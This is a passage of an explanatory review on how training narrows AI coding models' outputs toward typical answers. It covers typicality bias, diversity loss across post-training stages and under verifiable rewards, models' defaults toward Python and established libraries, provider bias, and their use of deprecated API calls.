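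The bias also affects answers that differ in usefulness. Without it, the loop's true reward must be 0.51β higher than the logarithm's for the two to be equally likely, because ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. With the bias, and α equal to β, the required difference doubles.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, both pretrained models without post-training. As the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above, an answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

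This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show how strongly the bias affects code. Familiar text may be clearer, and raters should reward clarity when they judge helpfulness. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't put 0.57 directly into the exponent. The ratings also measure general helpfulness, not preference between two working programs.

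A wider check covered four more preference data sets and five pretrained models. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check did not match answers for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one data set, so the results are weaker evidence about human preferences.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias, because raters prefer conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfect estimate of their preferences would preserve the bias.

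### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers, each with a probability, instead of one. The typical response to such a request is a varied list, whereas a model asked for a single joke will typically give the most typical one.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that asking a model for several answers with a probability for each made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. When they asked for US states, direct requests mostly returned a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities with its answers, the averages over ten trials were close to the frequencies of the state names in a large pretraining dataset.

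Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for probabilities. In a study with human raters, joke diversity rose from 1.83 to 2.93 on a four-point scale when the model wrote a list, and to 3.01 when the list included probabilities. The probabilities made a larger difference for stories and poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the correct ones and a version with probabilities covered 87.2%. With the wording from the original paper, the two methods were about equal, and the smaller Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities.

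The method mainly helps a programmer see the alternatives. Even if it recovered the pretraining frequencies perfectly, the logarithm would still come first, at 0.5, and the teacher would have to choose the loop from the list.

### Example answers from a few sources

Much of the narrowing happens before preference training, while the model learns from example answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues followed Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, through its training. The diversity of its poems fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after it learned from example answers, and then to 10.8% after preference training.

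Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the training stages in more detail in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including coding, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how each stage changed this diversity, as a percentage of the pretrained model's.

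| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples, all written by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think after its first stage. Its new examples came from more sources, and it recovered some of the lost diversity, but preference training then removed much of what it had recovered. The two versions ended with about the same diversity. A third group of models, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of their diversity but were much less accurate. Switching off reasoning in the Think version did not restore its diversity, so the narrowing does not come from the reasoning format.

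If two models write all of a student model's training examples, the student will tend to learn their defaults, whether or not those answers have many votes, copies or users elsewhere. Relatively few examples can be enough. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The same could happen with a coding style or a library.

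However, example answers do not always make a model's output less varied. In the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, models' output could be less or more varied than the data it was meant to match, depending on the model and the data set.

Models that judge other models could in theory make the problem worse, if training made them prefer predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two open model families, each with about 7 billion parameters. After training on example answers, the models wrote stories that were 9% and 25% less surprising per token, as measured by an unrelated model. Further training did not increase this effect. When the same models judged which of two stories was better, however, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The sample was small,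 and the results don't rule out an increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

### What happens when every correct answer earns the same reward

To train models to write code, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which gives a program 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. This reward doesn't depend on human taste, so it can't introduce typicality bias. Training can still favour the common answer, because the model learns only from the programs it happens to write.

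Take a simplified model with one adjustable score per answer, in which a higher score means a higher probability. It writes the logarithm with probability 0.5, the loop with 0.3 and a faulty program with 0.2, so its average reward is 0.8. The basic training rule changes each score, on average, in proportion to

p × (r − average reward)

The logarithm gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, the loop gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the faulty program gets 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16. Training rightly makes the faulty program less likely, but it also raises the logarithm more than the loop, even though both pass every test. At the next step the logarithm is even more common, and its lead over the loop grows again.

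d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe this as a feedback loop in which a small early advantage can decide the outcome. It is also hard to reverse. As a correct answer becomes rare, it seldom appears among the samples, so training seldom reinforces it.

A KL penalty works against this. The logarithm and the loop have the same reward, so they keep their ratio of 5 to 3 at the optimum π*. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and must be tuned carefully to prevent collapse. Some developers omit the penalty, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage.

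In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text to see what reinforcement learning amplifies. The mixtures included sets of worked problems in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 had solutions in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 had solutions in prose. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

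One format took over, usually within the first pass through the problems, but it was not always the most common one. A 150-million-parameter model first wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM, which gave more correct answers. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new model began with a similar split and TinyGSM was again more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 took over and the final accuracy was lower. A 1-billion-parameter model settled on prose, which had been its rarest format.

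In most runs the most accurate format became dominant, so reinforcement learning often corrects a poor preference learned in pretraining. In the exception, extra copies in the pretraining data were enough to make the worse format dominant, even though they hardly changed how often the model used it at the start of reinforcement learning. However, the models were small, and the formats differed in accuracy, unlike two programs that both pass their tests.

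The effect also appears in code, though it is smaller. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on programming problems. They measured how similar the resulting programs were using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores changes such as new variable names. In 2,745 comparisons with the original models, training on correctness alone made the programs more alike in 57.2% of cases and less alike in 36.1%, though the average change was modest. It also raised the share of programs that passed on the first attempt by 9.5 percentage points.

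The type of reward also affects how much diversity a model keeps. Karouzos and colleagues found that, among the Olmo 3 models that went straight to reinforcement learning, the one rewarded for passing code tests kept 90% of its diversity on coding tasks, while the one with general rewards kept all of it.

Developers can change the reward to avoid the narrowing. Some methods reward a program only if it is the sole success in a group of attempts, so a tenth copy of a working solution gets no reward. With one such method, Le Bronnec and colleagues found that programs became less alike in 66.9% of comparisons. Another approach stores one example of each correct solution the model has found and keeps training on all of them equally. d'Aliberti and colleagues report that this improved both accuracy and variety in small models. Both approaches preserve alternatives, but neither identifies which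 one suits a particular user.

### How narrow current models are

d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark called ModeBench from problems with many correct solutions, and used a program to identify which solution each answer contained. Their main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem differ:

1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 the result is 0.62. After sharpening to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 it is 0.50, and if one solution takes everything it is zero. Unlike a simple count of different correct answers, this measure does not rise just because a model is right more often.

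After reinforcement learning, an open model with 3 billion parameters gave less varied solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons. The largest drop was in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

Seven leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, got 99.1% of answers right on the three easiest of five difficulty levels, but two correct answers to the same problem differed only 23% of the time. The most varied of the small models reached 57%, though it answered only about a quarter of its prompts correctly. When GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of a set of Python problems 512 times, it found only one to four solutions per problem, although the problems had several hundred valid solutions on average.

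These are the most recent figures and the clearest sign that strong models still settle on very few answers. But the Python problems allow a function to return many different valid results, and ModeBench counts those results, not the ways of writing the function. Two functions that return the same text, one using a logarithm and the other a loop, would count as one solution. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the solution a model gives most often is popular among programmers. Because the seven models' developers have not released every stage of their training, the benchmark can't show which stage narrowed their answers.

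### When the most common answer is the right one

Some of the variety in a pretrained model's answers consists of mistakes, so narrowing is not always a loss. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among correct ones by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, about 38% of the lost diversity was narrowing among correct programs. On HumanEval, a similar set, it was less than 10%. The rest came from removing wrong answers. However, the Think model's correct HumanEval solutions were rather alike on a measure of program structure.

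Frequency can also be a useful sign of correctness. In majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and the software returns the most common answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, but with enough attempts the correct answer almost always wins the vote. It only has to be more common than each wrong answer, and it often is, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right.

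Majority voting can greatly improve accuracy. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained by Zhao and colleagues solved 33.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test, with single attempts. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 48.6%. A programmer who copies the top-voted answer from Stack Overflow relies on a similar principle, although human voters can see each other's votes and a model's attempts are independent.

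Voting helps little when the attempts are nearly identical. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on a set of school mathematics problems, a vote over 16 attempts improved the pretrained Olmo 3 by 24% but the Think version by only 0.4%. The Think version was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve, but its answers also varied too little for a vote to correct its errors. Variety also helps when a test can pick out the one program that works. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which pretrained models overtook their reinforcement-trained versions in mathematics and coding once both had many attempts.

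Voting does harm when the most common answer is wrong. If a popular mistake has a probability of 0.5 and the correct answer 0.3, sampling more answers makes the mistake more likely to win the vote. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting lowered every model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A vote among the 22 original byte-count answers would have failed in the same way.

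Voting also can't identify the most suitable answer when the prompt leaves out information needed to choose it. If the logarithm has a probability of 0.5, the loop 0.3 and the library call 0.2, a vote over many attempts almost always returns the logarithm, as a temperature near zero would. All three may be correct, so the vote measures only which one is most common across all the people who might have asked. If the teacher mentions the students, the loop's probability rises to 0.75 and the vote returns the loop.

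## Which languages, libraries and tools models choose

The teacher's course uses Java. If the request doesn't mention that either, the model will probably answer in Python, since it has to choose a language before it can write anything. Choices of language and library are easier to study than the choice between a logarithm and a loop. A script can identify them from the code, and public counts show which options have many users, which is what "popular" usually means for languages and libraries.

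In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming tasks that left the choice of language or library open. The models were GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku from Anthropic, and four open models. They came out between November 2022 and November 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

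### NumPy where the reference solution did without it

To test which libraries models choose, Twist and colleagues used 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of practical problems with reference solutions. They left out any task whose description named a library from its solution. Each model answered each task three times and was told to import and use at least one external library.

Every model used the same three libraries most: NumPy for arithmetic on arrays of numbers, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet imported NumPy in 340 tasks, and the reference solution did not use it in 152 of them (45%). For the other models, the share ranged from 35% to just under 45%. The claim that models use NumPy needlessly in up to 45% of cases comes from these figures, so it covers only tasks in which a model imported NumPy.

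However, "needlessly" is too strong. In one task, the model must fill a dictionary with lists of random integers and calculate the mean of each list. Plain Python can do this in a line or two, but the prompt required an external library, so NumPy was a reasonable choice. A task also counted if even one of its three answers imported NumPy. If a model imported NumPy in a fifth of its answers, independently each time, about 49% of tasks would count (1 − 0.8³).

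The reference is also only one possible solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't use NumPy in 32 of the 220 tasks whose reference used it, but those answers could still be correct.

Twist and colleagues repeated the experiment with two models and softer prompts to see how much the wording mattered. The same libraries dominated when the prompt made an external library optional or didn't mention one. Imports clearly fell only when the prompt told the models to use the standard library unless an external one was strictly necessary. The demand for a library therefore doesn't explain which libraries the models prefer. But the researchers counted only imports in this check, not departures from the reference solutions, so the 45% figure may still depend on the wording.

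A library probably needs to be both popular and widely applicable before models start adding it where plain code would do. Models overuse NumPy, which is popular and useful in almost any task that involves numbers. Scikit-learn, a machine learning library, is also popular but has a narrower purpose, and the reference solution did without it in only 4 to 8% of the tasks where models imported it.

Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, about as many as the 34 in the human-written reference solutions to the same tasks. Twist and colleagues were also surprised that the models used so few, since thousands of libraries are in regular use.

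### Established libraries and faster-growing rivals

Twist and colleagues gave the models more freedom by asking them to write the initial code for five kinds of Python project, 100 times each. All eight models used the library SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of their answers for a database project. The researchers then looked for libraries that did similar jobs to the models' favourites but were gaining GitHub stars faster.

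| Purpose | Library the models used | Faster-growing alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of data | pandas, 58% | Polars, never |
| Charts | Matplotlib, 57% | Plotly, in one task |
| Web server | Flask, 88% | FastAPI, 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask, 52% | Ray, 16% |

The first two rows give shares of benchmark tasks and the last two give shares of answers to a project request.

This is good evidence that the models preferred established libraries, but weaker evidence that they chose badly. Stars also measure popularity, and Ben Allal and colleagues' experiment gave little reason to treat them as a measure of quality. The comparison is between a library's accumulated use, which pretraining text reflects, and its recent growth. That text contains ten years of tutorials, questions and projects for the older library, and perhaps two for the newer one. Some models also had little chance to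 learn about the alternatives. Polars appeared in 2020, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the newer models, was less conservative. It used FastAPI in 48% of its web servers and Flask in 39%, while all four open models used Flask every time.

### Python for projects that need speed

Twist and colleagues tested which languages models choose on six benchmarks, after removing every task that named a language. Python appeared in the answers to 90 to 97% of tasks, depending on the model. The main exception was AixBench, a set of tasks based on comments in Java projects, where both Claude models used Java more often than Python. The task descriptions probably contained clues that made Java more likely.

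A short exercise works in almost any language, so Python is a sensible default for most of these tasks. The harder test used five projects for which Twist and colleagues considered Python a poor choice:

- a web server for many simultaneous requests
- an application with a graphical interface for several operating systems
- a trading platform with very short delays
- a library for running tasks in parallel
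- a command-line program for system-level work

Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. Other papers often quote this result as 58%, which is the share of combinations, not the share of programs written in Python. JavaScript was the most-used language in eight combinations, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

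The table shows the language each model used most often for two of the projects, and the language it ranked first when asked which would be best for the trading platform.

| Model | Web server | Trading platform | Recommended for trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | JavaScript, 73% | Python, 100% | C++ |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | JavaScript, 99% | Python, 96% | C++ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | JavaScript, 100% | Java, 63% | C++ |
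| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Python, 100% | Python, 100% | C++ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Go, 100% | Python, 100% | Rust |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | Python, 100% | Python, 100% | C++ |
| DeepSeek LLM | JavaScript, 94% | Python, 100% | C++ |
| Mistral 7B | JavaScript, 100% | Python, 53% | C++ |

Twist and colleagues judged suitability from published comparisons of languages, without running the programs or measuring their speed. Their judgement is convincing for the trading platform, where a delay of a fraction of a second can defeat the purpose, but less so for the graphical application, since many such programs don't need to be fast. The prompts also asked for "the initial code", and a developer may reasonably write a first version in Python and move the slow parts to another language later.

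The models often wrote code in a language other than their own top recommendation. Seven of the eight wrote the trading platform mostly in Python, yet none of them recommended Python first (last column of the table). Across all 40 combinations, the top recommendation matched the most-used language only seven times.

Twist and colleagues also compared the full rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of items the same way and −1 when they order every pair the opposite way. They found no significant correlation for any of the language projects. This result adds little evidence because the models used so few languages. For the web server, GPT-4o mini recommended twelve languages and used three, so nine of the twelve tied for last place in the usage ranking.

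### Choosing the language before writing the code

The mismatch suggests that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when they wrote code immediately. A typical reply names the language at the start of the code block, so the model commits to it within a few tokens.

Twist and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt with GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Coder: instructions to think step by step about the language, to double-check the choice, or to rank the best languages before writing code. The most-used language matched the model's own top recommendation in 23 of 30 cases with these additions, compared with 3 of 10 without them. After ranking the languages first, GPT-4o mini wrote the trading platform in C++ every time, when it had previously always used Python. It also began to write the parallel library mostly in Rust, so the finding that models never use Rust depends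 on the prompt.

Temperature had much less effect. GPT-4o mini always wrote the trading platform in Python at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1.5, Python's share fell to 65%, but almost none of the remaining answers used another language, so most of them probably contained no readable code. Qwen 2.5 Coder's choices hardly changed with temperature.

Many newer models reason before they answer, which might give them some of the benefit of these prompts without extra instruction. But the experiment covered only two models from 2024, so its results can't show how the models of 2026 choose. Twist and colleagues expected the preference to persist unless developers changed how they train and evaluate models. Newer models do still fall back on Python. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) gave five recent models problems to solve in Python, Java, Rust or OCaml. When the required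 language was unfamiliar, the models sometimes avoided it by writing a prototype in Python first.

The amount of Python in public code may not fully explain why models prefer it. Twist and colleagues point out that Python became the leading language on GitHub by number of contributors only in 2024, so training on an even sample of GitHub should produce more varied choices. They suspect that model developers include extra Python in pretraining or encourage it in post-training. Output sampling and preference training could also make models choose Python almost every time, even if its lead in the training data is modest, as they can with any common answer.

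The web server column supports the idea that popularity is only part of the cause. One model used JavaScript in all 100 of its answers, another always used Go, and a third always used Python. If the number of users decided the matter, models trained on broadly similar public code should have settled on the same language, so details of their individual training must also matter.

### How often the code works in each language

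A preference for Python would be easier to defend if models wrote Python better than they wrote other languages. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, using 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site that automatically judges solutions to programming exercises. Five models attempted every problem in nine languages, producing 135,495 programs. The table shows the percentage of programs that the judge accepted on the first attempt for three of the models. It also shows how many GitHub projects in each language have more than 100 stars.

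| Language | Projects | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8 | 67.9 | 42.0 |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.7 | 64.5 | 45.6 |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4 | 68.7 | 45.5 |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 39.2 |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8 | 58.6 | 38.4 |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
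| Racket | 450 | 20.8 | 17.1 | 2.0 |

Gu and colleagues call the pattern a Matthew effect, after the biblical saying that those who have will receive more. In the table, pass rates drop steeply for rare languages but differ little among common ones. Python had the highest pass rate for only one of the five models, DeepSeek-V3, where it led Java by less than half a point. DeepSeek-V3 did nearly as well in Go as in Python, though Go has about a quarter as many projects. A model seems to need a certain number of examples to learn a language, and examples beyond that help much less.

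In the study by Gu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 did worse in less popular languages almost entirely because of its results in Erlang and Racket. The study's summary also counts Go and Rust as less popular, which makes the gap look more general than it is. Those two languages had an average pass rate of 74%, against 76% for the five popular languages. Gu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 did 44.8 percentage points worse in the less popular group, but the pass rates they list give an average gap of only 28 points.

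Some of the failures may also have little to do with how well a model knows a language. Gemini 2.5 Flash's Java code failed to compile on 739 problems, and its Python code crashed on 726. Such similar numbers suggest a shared cause, perhaps that the judge required a function name or format the model did not use, which would crash Python code and stop Java code from compiling. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every Erlang problem, including the easy ones, which also suggests a format problem.

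*Why Elixir Is the Best Language for LLMs* (Davenport, 2026), an article on an AI coding company's blog, cites a benchmark with the opposite result. AutoCodeBench, from the Chinese company Tencent, has about 196 problems in each of 20 languages. In Elixir, which has far less public code than Python, 97.5% of the problems were solved by at least one of the models tested. For Python the figure was 63.3%, the lowest of any language. But each language has its own problems, and the Python ones may be harder. Gu and colleagues used the same problems in every language, so their comparison is fairer. The Elixir result still shows that models can write a less common language well.

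High scores in Python may also overstate what models can do, because so many benchmarks use it. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova et al. (2026) extended a well-known Python benchmark to other languages and tested 24 models. They found large differences between languages and signs that models had overfitted to Python, adapting to Python tests in a way that did not carry over to the same kind of problem in other languages.

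### When the familiar language is the better choice

If a model is more likely to get a Python program right, Python may be the best-suited answer even for a task that another language would serve better in expert hands. Suppose a working program in language ℓ is worth v and the model writes one with probability p, while a failed program is worth nothing. Python is the better choice when

p(Python) × v(Python) > p(ℓ) × v(ℓ)

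DeepSeek-V3's pass rates were 79.8% in Python and 71.2% in Rust, so a working Rust program has to be worth at least 12% more than a working Python one to justify the higher risk of failure. For GPT-4o mini, it has to be worth 75% more. A working Erlang program from DeepSeek-V3 has to be worth more than three times as much as a working Python one.

This is a reasonable defence of choosing Python over Erlang, and sometimes over Rust. It doesn't justify using Python for the trading platform, for which seven of the eight models recommended C++. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate in C++ was only one point lower than in Python, so a C++ version would need to be worth 1% more to justify the choice. For software that has to react quickly, it is surely worth more than that. By the same calculation, Python is the wrong choice for the teacher, because a working Python function is worth nothing in a Java course.

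The advantage shrinks further when the model can try again. If tests reveal every failure and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For DeepSeek-V3, this is 99.2% in Python and 97.6% in Rust. A model's attempts tend to resemble each other, so the real improvement is smaller. But many failures in compiled languages are compile errors, which an agent can see and correct by itself.

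Agents use more tokens when they write in unfamiliar languages. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* found consistent differences in token use between languages after controlling for problem difficulty. In unfamiliar languages, the agents repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile.

Gu and colleagues found a similar problem with frameworks, the larger packages that give an application its structure. They asked coding tools based on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 to build 17 applications, such as a library management system, with each of six combinations of frameworks. The researchers wrote no code and only passed error messages back to the tools. Applications built with Django, a long-established Python framework, or with two popular combinations for Java and JavaScript usually worked within three attempts. Those built with a combination of two newer frameworks, Svelte and FastAPI,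 or with one based on Rust often needed more than five attempts or never worked.

The amount of written help available for a framework fits the results better than its number of GitHub stars, as one would expect if models learn from text. FastAPI has slightly more stars than Django, 89,400 against 85,000, but Gu and colleagues list over 100,000 Stack Overflow questions for Django and only about 20,000 for FastAPI. Six combinations are too few to establish that written help matters more, and the newer frameworks may have been harder to use for other reasons. Since the prompts named the frameworks, the experiment measured how well the tools used them, not which ones they would have chosen.

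### How the preference could reinforce itself

Gu and colleagues argue that these differences could lead to a feedback loop. Because models work best with popular technologies, developers who rely on models would choose those technologies and publish more code that uses them, and the next models would learn from that code. Only the first step, that models work best with popular technologies, has been measured, mainly by comparing common languages with very rare ones. Gu and colleagues describe AI's effect on adoption, apart from the advantages popular languages already had, as an open question.

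A loop of this kind also happens only if models exaggerate existing preferences, rather than just reproduce them. If, for illustration, two languages have 60% and 40% of all code, and models write half of all new code in those same proportions, the shares don't change. But if the models square the proportions and rescale them to add up to 100%, as a temperature of 0.5 would for a choice that depends on one token, they write 69% of their code in the first language. Its share of new code rises to about 65%, and the next model learns from data in which it has a larger lead. Twist and colleagues' results suggest that models would sharpen the proportions in this way.

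Most of the evidence for the second step, in which models influence developers, is opinions and trends. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* argues that developers are moving towards technologies that work well with AI tools, and reports that 80% of new users try its Copilot assistant within their first week. GitHub sells Copilot, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Idan Gazit, who leads the GitHub Next team, likewise said in an interview quoted by InfoQ (2026) that developers now ask how much help a model will give them in a particular language. Nearly half of the new AI projects on GitHub in 2025 began in Python, but InfoQ attributes this to Python's use in training models and building prototypes, an explanation that doesn't depend on coding assistants.

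Other evidence points the other way. In a 2025 survey of developers, project requirements were still the most common reason for changing languages (JetBrains, *Programming Language Migration 2025*, 2026). GitHub argues in its own article that AI makes powerful but complicated languages much easier to use, which should help them spread. In *Fast and Hard Code* (2026), Ronacher, a long-time Rust programmer, has seen people who previously avoided Rust publish programs in it, because an agent can write a language its user doesn't know. Ronacher's other examples include a component of a Cloudflare service and a coding agent from Vercel, both written in Zig, which has far fewer users than Python.

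These examples are anecdotal, but they show why a model's default need not determine what people build. The loop depends on developers leaving the choice to the model. A developer who asks for Rust or Zig interrupts it, and the resulting code adds to the Rust and Zig available for training later models.

### Preferences for particular companies

A model may also recommend a product because of the company behind it. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "provider bias" for models' tendency to favour the services of particular companies, such as certain cloud providers, when they write code. This bias is hard to distinguish from a preference for popular answers, because the largest providers also have the most users and the most documentation.

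Comparing models from different companies is a better test, because their recommendations should differ if each model favours its own maker's products, but should be the same if they all favour popular products.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, made such a comparison for Amplifying, a company that sells to makers of developer tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject. They asked three coding agents 60 questions about which tools to use, in five software projects. One agent ran Claude Sonnet 5, and the others ran two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. They asked every question in both English and Chinese, and collected 1,860 responses.

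In English, the three models mostly agreed, and about 96% of the Chinese models' main recommendations were Western tools. When asked which language model an application should call, Kimi K3 most often recommended Claude, which competes with its maker's models. This counts against a general preference for the maker's products, at least for Kimi K3 in English. Claude's popularity among English-speaking developers would explain the recommendation. Training on example answers written by Claude would also explain it, since a model trained on another model's answers tends to learn that model's defaults. Claude Sonnet 5's recommendations are less informative on this point, because a preference for Claude could reflect either Claude's popularity or a preference for its maker's products.

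When Ong and Vikati asked the same models the same questions about the same software projects in Chinese, the recommendations changed. This is consistent with the models using the language of the question as a clue to who is asking, and recommending what developers in that setting tend to use. A fixed preference for certain companies wouldn't produce this change.

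## When the popular answer is outdated or insecure

After choosing a library, a model must also choose which functions to call and which version to install. A call that was right in 2019 may fail today, and a widely used version may have a security flaw that a later release fixed. These choices are easier to judge than the choice between pandas and Polars, because the maintainers state which call they recommend and which release is the latest.

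### Why age favours the old call

A library's API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions it offers to other programs. A deprecated function still works for a time, but the maintainers advise against it and plan to remove it. For example, SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, moved its function for counting combinations:

```python
from scipy.misc import comb      # deprecated
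from scipy.special import comb   # replacement

comb(5, 2)   # ways to choose 2 items from 5: 10
```

Only the import differs, and nothing in the old line indicates that it is outdated. Suppose programmers publish 1,000 files a year with the old import for ten years, and then all switch to the new one. Two years later, the public code contains 10,000 old imports and 2,000 new ones. A model that reproduced these proportions would write the new import one time in six, although nobody had written the old one for two years. At a temperature of 0.5, it would write the new import one time in 26 if the choice depended on a single token.

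Programmers are slow to replace outdated calls. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which developers eventually upgraded only 22% of them. A deprecation may be announced once in the release notes while the old call remains in thousands of programs. The training text also contains few clues to when code was written, because a source file seldom gives its date and the library's version is usually in a separate file.

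### Deprecated calls in completions

To measure the effect, Wang, Huang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated calls and their replacements from eight Python libraries. They searched public code for functions that used these calls, and found 9,022 with a deprecated call and 19,103 with a replacement. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models write the next line. The results describe models from early 2024 or before, including CodeLlama and GPT-3.5.

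If D completions used the deprecated call and R used its replacement, the deprecated rate is

D / (D + R)

The rate ranged from 25% to 37% across the models. GPT-3.5 had the highest, at 37.4%, which later papers sometimes quote as the share of all its calls. But it used one of the two calls in only 13.2% of its completions, so about 5% of all its completions used the deprecated one. The completions that used neither call used other functions or took a different approach, and the study did not check whether they worked.

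The surrounding code had a much larger effect than the choice of model. The deprecated rate was 70 to 90% in functions that originally contained the old call, and 9 to 18% in functions that originally contained the new one. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of old and new functions, GPT-3.5's would have been about 49%. Some prompts made the expected call almost obvious. One checked that PyTorch, a machine learning library, was at version 1.9 or later, just before a call that was introduced in version 1.9.

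Following the surrounding code is often sensible, since a project that depends on an old release may need the old call. It becomes a problem when the project has moved to a new release but some of its code still uses old calls. The 9 to 18% figure is better evidence of a bias towards old calls, because in those cases the surrounding code pointed to the new call.

The rate also varied by library. It was about 20% or less for NumPy but 50 to 70% for PyTorch, which had moved many functions to a new location. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that models confuse old and new calls most when the old and new code look alike. This fits PyTorch, but seaborn, a charting library, still had rates of 20 to 60% even though its old and new code was the least similar of all eight libraries.

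Given identical surrounding code, a model may use either a deprecated call or its replacement. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) sampled five completions of a function that checks whether an object is close to its goal. One used the deprecated torch.norm, one used its replacement, torch.linalg.norm, and three measured closeness in other ways. They then trained three small code models to make deprecated calls less likely without prescribing a substitute. This worked, but it was much harder for calls that maintainers had deprecated after the model's training data ended. One likely reason is that the data contained the old calls and little or nothing of their replacements.

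### When the prompt describes the change

Outdated training data is not the only problem, because models often fail to write working code for a changed library even when the prompt describes the change. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 270 changes to Python libraries released after December 2023. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of CodeLlama, a description of each change and asked for an example of the updated call. On average, 74.6% of the programs used the new information at least in part, and only 42.6% of those ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, 66.4% ran.

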